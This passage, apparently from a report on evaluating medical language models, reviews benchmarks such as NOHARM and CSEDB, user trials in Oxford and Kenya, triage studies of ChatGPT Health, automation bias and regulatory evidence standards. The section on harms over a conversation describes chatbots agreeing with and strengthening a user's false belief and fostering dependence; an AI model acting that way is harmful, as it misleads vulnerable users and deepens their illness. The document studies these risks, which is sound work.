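A gap between average scores is a different kind of evidence from a correlation, and is easier to misread. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84–90% on knowledge tests, 45–69% on practice tasks and 40–50% on safety assessments. The review concludes that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness.

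These ranges come from different models taking different tests with different scoring. The practice range includes DiagnosisArena (46%), made from difficult cases in leading medical journals; MedAgentBench (70%), in which a model carries out tasks in a simulated hospital record system; and HealthBench (60%), which awards points for what a model says in a conversation. Earning 60% of the points for a conversation does not indicate less ability than answering 85% of exam questions correctly. The reviewers judged the measures too varied to combine in a meta-analysis.

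Comparing knowledge with practice requires testing the same models, ideally on the same cases. The review cites one comparison in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when the model had to obtain the information through conversation. That 19-point drop is better evidence of a gap between knowledge and practice than the difference between the review's ranges.

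### NOHARM: 100 consultations and 4,249 possible actions

NOHARM, the benchmark that includes the melanoma patient, was designed to measure how much harm a wrong decision could do, which these other studies do not measure. Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They selected 100, ten from each of ten specialties (psychiatry was not included), and altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients.

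Wu and colleagues used eight language models to generate actions a doctor might take in each case, both good and bad. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Potential harm from getting it wrong |
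|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should do this | Severe, moderate or mild harm if omitted |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None assigned |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Mild, moderate or severe harm if done |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The model under test writes a free-text plan, and other language models match the plan to the list of actions. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's matched recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate. Recall, $R$, is the share of the appropriate actions that the model included. Both are weighted by severity, and the overall score is

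$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24, so leaving out one action that prevents severe harm lowers recall as much as leaving out 24 that prevent mild harm. Wu and colleagues searched for weights at which a small change would barely affect the ranking of the models, and chose the lowest that met their criterion. The weights are therefore not a medical judgement that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

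Their newest version, from July 2026, covers 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. In the main analysis, which used 20 recent models and all four tools, the plans risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, compared with 76.6% in the original 2025 version, which tested 31 models. Graph-based benchmarks can miss such errors because a question like "What is the relation between lithium and bipolar disorder?" already names the drug. The question can reveal that a model rejects a good treatment when someone suggests it, but not that the model would never have thought of the treatment.

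Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. The grading was also strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but did not state it. However, precision covers only recommendations that match something on the list, so it could miss a dangerous suggestion that nobody had anticipated. Wu and colleagues caution against reading the percentages as rates of harm in clinics.

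The benchmark is also smaller than its 1,100 tasks suggest. Besides the 100 original cases, there are ten variants of each, with changes that should not affect the advice. Scores on versions of the same case are not independent, and Wu and colleagues put the correlation between them, $r$, at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent tasks:

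$$n = \frac{1100}{1 + (11-1)\,r},$$

which is between about 116 and 183. Every model scored lower on the variants, so they are still useful as a test of robustness.

In the 2025 version, safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Each of these scores therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in safety scores. Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation with MedQA, possibly because of another ceiling effect, since the best models now answer nearly all of its questions correctly. The 2026 version omits these comparisons.

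None of this shows that doctors are safer than AI systems. The best model in the 2025 version beat generalist physicians by 9.7 percentage points, and in the 2026 version many AI systems working alone scored higher than physicians who used one.

### CSEDB: a separate score for safety

The Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) is closer to MHGraphBench in that it tests contraindications directly. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,069 open-ended questions about invented patients in 26 hospital departments. They scored the answers on 17 safety criteria and 13 effectiveness criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5 for clinical risk. A typical safety question tests whether a model would give codeine to a child.

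Six models averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. The models differed widely on fatal drug interactions, where MedGPT scored 99%, OpenAI's o3 67%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1%.

The lowest of these scores is hard to believe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored only 10% on diagnosing common conditions, yet its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 88% of the original MedQA questions correctly in Bedi and colleagues' test. It seems more likely that the form of its answers didn't match the scoring rules than that it knew almost nothing. The highest scores also call for caution, because MedGPT, which led with 91.2% for safety, is a product of Medlinker, where several of the researchers who built the benchmark work.

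Wang and colleagues did not test the same models on a knowledge benchmark, so their results can't show whether knowledge scores predict CSEDB scores. They do show that a single figure for "safety" means little across tests. The review of 39 benchmarks includes CSEDB and puts safety at 40–50%, but CSEDB's average and best safety scores are both higher.

### Doctors' exam scores do predict patient outcomes

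Doctors' exam scores are associated with their patients' mortality, which is a reason not to dismiss exam scores altogether. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. The USMLE is the American medical licensing exam and the source of the MedQA questions. After adjustment for factors such as the patients' age and other illnesses, a one-standard-deviation increase in a physician's score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%).

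About 2.7% of the patients in the study died. At that rate, 6% lower odds means between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which is a large difference for an exam taken years earlier to predict. Some of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the exam, but other research has found similar links. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in two postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action. It also cites a 2014 American study in which patients of foreign-trained doctors with lower licensing scores had higher mortality a decade later.

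The relationship is modest, and not every study finds one. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a review that found minimal correlation between exam scores and supervisors' ratings of young doctors. It also argues that crediting patient outcomes to one doctor's score oversimplifies teamwork. Abulela and colleagues themselves attribute only about 5% of the variability in mortality to differences between physicians, and 12% to differences between hospitals. High scorers may also differ from low scorers in ways the study did not measure, such as diligence.

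Still, doctors' exam scores seem to help predict how they treat patients. There are several reasons to expect the same score to be less predictive for a model.

Every physician in the Pennsylvania data had finished medical school and treated patients under supervision. Their exam scores therefore reflected differences among people who had already shown that they could take a history, notice a deteriorating patient and ask for help. A model can earn the same score without having shown any of this. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* likens judging clinical readiness by exams to judging someone's driving by a written test on traffic rules. Countries use written tests for drivers but also require a road test.

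Exam knowledge is also hard for people to acquire. A student who has mastered it has probably worked steadily, reasoned well and seen many patients, so the score partly measures those things. A language model can learn the same material from text alone. The ten models Zhao and colleagues tested recalled guidelines almost perfectly but earned 16% of the points for recommendations, a combination that would be very odd in a doctor. The hidden factor behind a model's score is more often its size, which, as Kearns notes, has no counterpart in human populations.

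Finally, far less data exists on models than on physicians. Abulela and colleagues compared patient deaths across 1,744 physicians. Studies of models compare at most a few dozen on the same task, many of them closely related, and use ratings or matched answers instead of patient outcomes. More than half of the results in Kim and Yoon's collection came from the GPT family.

These reasons weaken the analogy, but it still partly holds. If larger models both score higher on knowledge tests and produce better clinical decisions, a knowledge score predicts decision quality to some extent, whatever causes the correlation. The score would stop being a useful predictor if a developer raised it by training on exam questions without improving anything else.

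### Weak evidence and no evidence

A benchmark score usually provides some evidence of safety. A result is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is.

Suppose that 95% of the systems that would be safe in a given clinic score high on a knowledge test, and so do 80% of the unsafe ones. Suppose also that before the test a system has a 20% chance of being safe, or odds of 1 to 4. (Nobody has measured these figures, so they only illustrate the method.) Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. After a high score,

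$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 0.30,$$

which is a probability of 23%. After a low score,

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.05}{0.20} \approx 0.06,$$

which is a probability of 6%. A high score barely changes the estimate, from 20% to 23%, because most unsafe systems get one too. A low score cuts it by more than two thirds. On these assumptions the test is a reasonable way to reject systems and a poor way to approve them.

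*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) calls benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for predicting how a model will perform in use. Even "necessary" can be too strong, because a clinical tool that looks up every drug before answering might be safe even if the model inside it does badly on a test of memory.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If a system scored high on five independent tests with these properties, its chance of being safe would rise from 20% to about 37%. But medical benchmarks are strongly correlated with one another, so five high scores are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. A single test that only 20% of unsafe systems passed would raise the chance of safety more, from 20% to 54%.

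If every system under consideration scores high, whether safe or unsafe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score provides no evidence about safety. The ratio for guideline recall is close to 1 among the ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

MHGraphBench has the opposite problem. Its scores are far from the ceiling, but doubtful labels and formatting problems could give a safe system a low score. If half of the safe systems and 60% of the unsafe ones scored low, a low score would reduce the chance that a system is safe only from 20% to 17%, and a high score would raise it only to 24%. Correcting the labels would make both results more informative, because fewer safe systems would score low for reasons unrelated to safety.

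## What happens when patients and clinicians use the model

The tests described so far score a model's answers to questions that researchers prepared. In practice, a patient or doctor decides what to type, reads the reply and chooses whether to act on it. Two very different trials of GPT-4o with real users show how much this matters. In an Oxford trial, it was one of three models that gave members of the public no advantage over a search engine. In Kenyan clinics, an assistant that used GPT-4o improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans.

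### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues published the Oxford trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Nearly 1,300 people took part online, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Participants received scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. They had to decide what was probably wrong and what to do next, for example whether to see a GP or go to hospital.

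The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or some other method, which for most of the last group meant a search engine. They also gave the scenarios, which covered ten conditions, directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the main results:

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
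| People using a model | under 35% | about 44% |
| People using other methods | over 40% | no worse than with a model |

The models' 95% accuracy in identifying the condition was a poor guide to the quality of their advice, since they recommended the right action only 56% of the time when given the whole scenario. People using the models scored about 12 points lower than the models alone on the action and 60 points lower on the condition.

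Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes produced misleading replies. Many replies mixed good and bad suggestions. Participants struggled to tell them apart, and some ignored a correct diagnosis.

Two participants described the same subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One told GPT-4o that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and it correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. The word "suddenly" is medical information, because abrupt onset is the classic warning sign of such a bleed, though Science News presents the difference as a small change in wording. A doctor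 would ask how quickly the headache came on. A test that supplies the whole scenario, including the speed of onset, can't show whether a model would ask.

Developers often avoid the expense of a human trial by having a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated interactions, like existing benchmarks, fail to predict the problems that arise with human users. This is probably because a simulated patient clearly and fully reports the scenario in its instructions, which many of the human participants did not do.

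However, the participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows when it began without having to read it, but may be frightened or confused. The three models were state of the art in late 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

Changing how a chatbot conducts the conversation can help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) was open to 5,960 US adults using the Google Health app and compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each person's health, and participants more often felt prepared. Ratings of medical safety were similarly high in all three groups. The gain seems to have come from the structure of the conversation, which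 a test of medical facts doesn't measure. Participants answered the survey right after the chat, so it can't show whether their appointments went better.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judges how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 60 case descriptions and entered each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it chose too low a level.

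Those 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate was 17%. Neither figure estimates how often real users would get dangerous advice, because the researchers chose the mix of emergencies.

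OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). In its reply to the study, reported by Medical Economics, the company objected that people are meant to use the product over several messages and that its release was still limited. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people will bring emergencies to it whatever OpenAI intends. ISO's term for this is reasonably foreseeable misuse.

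The objection about single messages has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 descriptions to six other models and varied the wording and the form of the answer. On the same four emergency descriptions, the error rate changed threefold:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
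|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

The free-text answers to the rewritten symptom-only cases typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis, they added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a home test was high or the patient couldn't do one. Two of the six language models being tested then had to assign each answer to one of the four levels, and they often chose "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten descriptions made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and in a real conversation the patient could reply with that information.

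Letter answers don't always score better than free-text answers. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so its results still hold for the prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. But a rate that depends this much on the answer format is a weak basis for calling any chatbot safe or unsafe.

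Another fault, which is harder to attribute to the format, is that ChatGPT Health inconsistently displayed a banner linking to the US suicide helpline. In one case, a 27-year-old man reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. The banner is part of the product around the model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the fault.

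Studies of other triage tools have found lower error rates. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2%, and none of the studies it reviewed attributed a serious adverse event to AI triage. The studies define under-triage differently, and the one with the lowest rate may have counted only cases that could cause harm.

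### Doctors who follow wrong advice or ignore right advice

Doctors can recognise some of a model's mistakes, but they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment measured deference to a simulated system, so it doesn't show how often automation bias harms patients.

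Physicians can defer to language models in the same way and still become more accurate overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases with and without a model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% without it to 82.6% with it. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and resisted it 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

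Whether such a tool helps depends on who is right when the two disagree. Let $w$ be the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the doctor wrong, and suppose the doctor is right in the rest. If doctors adopt a share $a$ of the right advice and resist a share $s$ of the wrong advice, the change in accuracy per disagreement is

$$\Delta = wa - (1-w)(1-s).$$

With the physicians' figures for $a$ and $s$, the model helps if it is right in more than about 36% of disagreements. A benchmark score does not give $w$, because $w$ also depends on the doctors. Take a model that is right on 90% of yes/no questions, and suppose that its errors are independent of the doctors' errors:

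| | Doctors right 70% of the time | Doctors right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor wrong | 27% of questions | 4.5% |
| Model wrong, doctor right | 7% | 9.5% |
| Doctors' accuracy with the model | 85% | 94.5% |

The same model raises the first group's accuracy by 15 points and slightly lowers the second's. (Experts may defer less than other doctors, as the very experienced radiologists did, which would reduce or reverse the loss.)

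Physicians followed advice more often when it came with a citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. They adopted 77% of the right advice with a supporting citation and 34% of the right advice without one. They resisted only 35% of the wrong advice with a citation, compared with 92% without one. By the formula above, those citations improve decisions only if the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

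Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

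Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a second trial by Goh's group, in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave a first or a second opinion. Doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. How doctors use the tool may matter as much as the model it contains. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that benefits are larger when doctors are trained in AI or the tool is part of a collaborative workflow.

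Over-reliance may be less common in ordinary practice than in experiments where researchers plant errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care, in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored it.

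### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinical staff are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Penda's software assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what an officer types into the patient's record. It offers advice without being asked and shows red alerts for serious problems. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said the tool prompted her to make a referral she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

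**Errors and quality of care.** OpenAI and Penda first studied the assistant in 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had access to it. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical tool. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and judged that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan (adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). But the trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

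**Patient outcomes.** The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results can differ in direction because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients without the assistant and 90 with it, while another supplied 24 and 329. The confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

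Ignored advice may be part of the reason. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a red alert. They considered its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged that the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The main outcome also had little room to improve, since about 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the assistant.

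The paper's abstract calls the assistance safe, and reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to it. By the rule of three, no such events in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600, even if the reviewers would have recognised every case. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference between the groups is not evidence of equal safety. Detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

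The trial compared the whole package with ordinary care, so it can't separate the model's effect from that of the alerts or the instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. A knowledge score could not have predicted the gain, though. One group in the Oxford trial also used a version of GPT-4o, but participants in that trial often left out information the model needed. In Nairobi, trained staff examined the patients, typed in the findings and received the advice while they could still act on it.

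### Harms that build up over a conversation

Tests of psychiatric triage often use a single message too. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 cases covering conditions such as psychosis, eating disorders and suicidality. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies as less urgent than they were (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), but all 23 answers still recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In 97% of all errors on the test, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the label called for.

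This result is encouraging for a chatbot that receives the facts. The typical message was 564 words long and had to contain everything needed to judge the urgency. Someone in a crisis may write only two lines. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that people with mania or paranoia may lack insight into their condition and want to discuss their plans or fears instead of their health.

A man in a manic episode might ask a chatbot to improve a business plan. The next day he asks for help with a resignation letter, and at four in the morning he asks how to borrow against his house. Each reply could be competent and harmless on its own. The danger is in the sequence of requests, which suggests that he is sleeping little and taking increasingly large risks. A chatbot that treats each request separately would miss this pattern, and so would a benchmark that scores each answer separately.

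A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so if it agrees early on that a user's neighbours are spying on them, later replies may build on that. The user may take the agreement as confirmation and add more details. Dependence is another harm that develops over time, and it can do so even if no single answer is wrong, for example when someone talks to a chatbot every night and gradually stops seeing friends or a therapist.

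MHGraphBench can test whether a model links a drug to bipolar disorder, but a one-letter answer can't show any of these harms. Weilnhammer and colleagues call for tests in which the chatbot has to draw out the relevant information through conversation, which could show whether it asks the man about his sleep. Measuring dependence or a strengthening delusion would also require following people over weeks, because these harms are changes in the person.

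## What evidence a claim of clinical safety needs

Medical regulators had a method for judging software before chatbots arrived, and that method can use evidence like a benchmark score. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* in 2017. This guidance describes how a manufacturer should evaluate software that has a medical purpose, and each country can adopt it in its own way.

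### The three parts of clinical evaluation

IMDRF divides the evaluation into three parts and expects every product to pass all of them.

| Part | What the manufacturer has to show | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Medicine accepts the link between the software's output and the patient's condition | Guidelines, published studies, new trials |
| Analytical validation | The software turns its input into accurate, reliable and precise output | Software tests, curated databases, patient data collected earlier |
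| Clinical validation | People who use the output achieve clinically meaningful results, with the intended patients and in the intended setting | Studies of the same use, or new clinical data |

Agreement with a reference graph is mainly evidence for analytical validation, for which IMDRF lists curated databases as a source. Analytical validation also requires repeatability, which a benchmark can't measure if it uses each question only once. The manufacturer must also show that the software meets its specification, and a general chatbot has no specification for psychiatric prescribing.

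A benchmark score assumes that the reference knowledge graph is medically sound. Trials and guidelines support the triple "lithium, indication, bipolar disorder", and a model's agreement with it adds no further support. The score also provides no evidence about how the model affects patients or users, since the test includes neither.

Clinical validation does not always require evidence that patients live longer. Under European Commission guidance, the benefit of medical software may lie in giving accurate information about patients, while their final outcome depends on later tests and treatments. A question about lithium and bipolar disorder contains no information about any patient, so a correct answer does not show this benefit.

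IMDRF asks for more rigorous evidence as the risk rises. It sorts software into four categories according to how serious the patient's condition is and how much the decision depends on the software. For a serious condition, a tool that only informs a clinician is in category I, the lowest. The same model moves to category III if the manufacturer lets it diagnose or treat that condition. A manufacturer that can't produce the evidence can instead narrow the intended use to one that the available evidence supports.

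### A hazard log for one contraindication

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to write a clinical safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The manufacturer keeps a hazard log, which lists the things that could go wrong, with the causes, severity, likelihood and controls for each. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, is responsible for this work. IMDRF (2025) gives manufacturers elsewhere examples of how to link a product's features to its risks.

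Consider an assistant that helps doctors to choose antidepressants. One of its hazards is that it may suggest bupropion, which can cause seizures, for a patient who also has bulimia. An entry in the log might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | What a graph benchmark can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant suggests bupropion to a patient with bulimia | A wrong answer about this pair is a reason to list the hazard |
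| Causes | The model doesn't know the contraindication, or nobody has recorded the bulimia | Evidence about the first cause only |
| Severity | High, because a seizure can be fatal | Nothing |
| Likelihood | Depends on the patients, the records, the model and the checks | A rough guide to the model's part |
| Controls | A question about eating disorders, a rule that blocks the drug, a pharmacist's check | Nothing |
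| Remaining risk | The risk with all the controls working as they do in practice | Nothing |
| Responsible clinician | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing |

The likelihood can be written as a product. Take the patients for whom the assistant would normally suggest bupropion. Let $q$ be the share who have bulimia and $u$ the share of those whose bulimia is unknown to the assistant. For the rest, the model overlooks the contraindication with probability $m$. A doctor or pharmacist stops a share $d$ of the bad suggestions, and a patient who takes the drug has a seizure with probability $h$. The probability of a seizure from this hazard is then

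$$p = q\,[\,u + (1-u)\,m\,]\,(1-d)\,h.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that $q$ is 1%, $u$ is 40%, $m$ is 10%, $d$ is 50% and $h$ is 5%. Among 100,000 patients, the assistant would cause about 11.5 seizures. If the model never overlooked a recorded contraindication, the number would fall only to 10. If the assistant instead asked every patient about eating disorders, which reduced $u$ to 10%, the number would fall to fewer than 5.

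A benchmark gives evidence only about $m$, and that evidence is imperfect because a model that recognises a contraindication when asked may not mention it unprompted. A developer can also reduce $m$ without improving the model's memory, by adding a fixed rule that checks each suggestion against a list of contraindications. A knowledge graph could supply that list, but its missing links would then become hazards too.

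### From past records to monitoring after release

The other values in the formula have to come from studies of patients and clinicians. Researchers usually order these studies to expose patients to the system gradually.

| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past records | The model gives advice on patients whom doctors have already treated | Common errors, and worse results for some groups of patients | Facts that nobody recorded, and how doctors react to the advice |
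| Silent running | The model works on current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output | Late or missing data, software faults, frequent disagreement with clinicians | Whether the advice would change care |
| Supervised early use | A small number of clinicians use the system under close observation | Misread advice, ignored alerts, extra work, common harms | Rare harms, and benefit compared with ordinary care |
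| Controlled trial | Researchers assign patients or clinicians to work with or without the system, usually at random | Differences in care and in common outcomes | Rare harms, and results in other settings |
| Monitoring after release | The manufacturer and regulators collect complaints, incidents and performance data | Rare harms, and problems that follow an update | Harms that nobody reports, and often whether the system caused them |

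DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the third stage. Researchers who follow it report the system's accuracy and also describe who used it, how they used it and what went wrong. These details would help estimate $d$, the share of bad suggestions that people stop.

The number of patients limits which harms any stage can detect. A harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring at all among 100 patients and a 39% chance among 500. It is almost certain to occur among 10,000 patients, but someone still has to recognise it.

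A question set such as MHGraphBench comes before the first stage because it uses no patient records. Much of the research on newer systems has gone little further. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of systems that plan and carry out several steps, found that most studies rely on public datasets, past records, simulated clinics or limited expert evaluation.

### More autonomy requires more evidence

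A system that acts on its own advice needs stronger evidence of safety than one that only explains what a scan is. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines four such levels and matches each with the evidence it requires.

| Level | What the system may do | Example | What an evaluation should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain, without personal advice | "What is MRI?" | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
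| L1 | Extract and combine information | List the drugs in a discharge note | Missing facts, and whether each statement traces back to a source |
| L2 | Recommend something for a patient | Judge whether an MRI is appropriate | Consistent reasoning, well-judged confidence, rates of contraindicated advice |
| L3 | Prepare actions for a clinician to approve | Draft an order for an MRI | Success under supervision, correct use of other software, a full record of each step |

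The survey treats exam questions as inexpensive tests of factual knowledge, useful for screening tools at the two lowest levels (L0 and L1). Questions from a knowledge graph seem to belong there too. At L2, the rate of contraindicated advice is the share of recommendations that a patient should not receive, not the share of contraindication labels that a model matches. Problems from lower levels carry over to higher ones, so an L3 system needs the evidence for L0 to L2 as well. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) also advises assessing a system's readiness level by level, because a model that does well on a static test may fail when it has to use other software or manage a long record.

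For clinical use, Ye, Dineen and colleagues prefer a system that handles 20% of cases with 99% accuracy to one that handles 80% of cases with 80% accuracy. In 1,000 cases, the first makes 2 errors and leaves 800 cases to clinicians, while the second makes 160 errors and leaves 200. The first is safer only if clinicians have time for the 800, since a patient who waits too long for a prescription can also be harmed.

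The scale ends with systems that wait for a clinician's approval. In the survey, systems that carry out low-risk steps on their own are only a future possibility, but Utah has already authorised pilots meant to reach that level of autonomy.

### Agreement with physicians in Utah's pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, while it collects data. Its first prescribing pilot, launched in January 2026, lets a chatbot from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The pilot originally covered 192 drugs, including bupropion.

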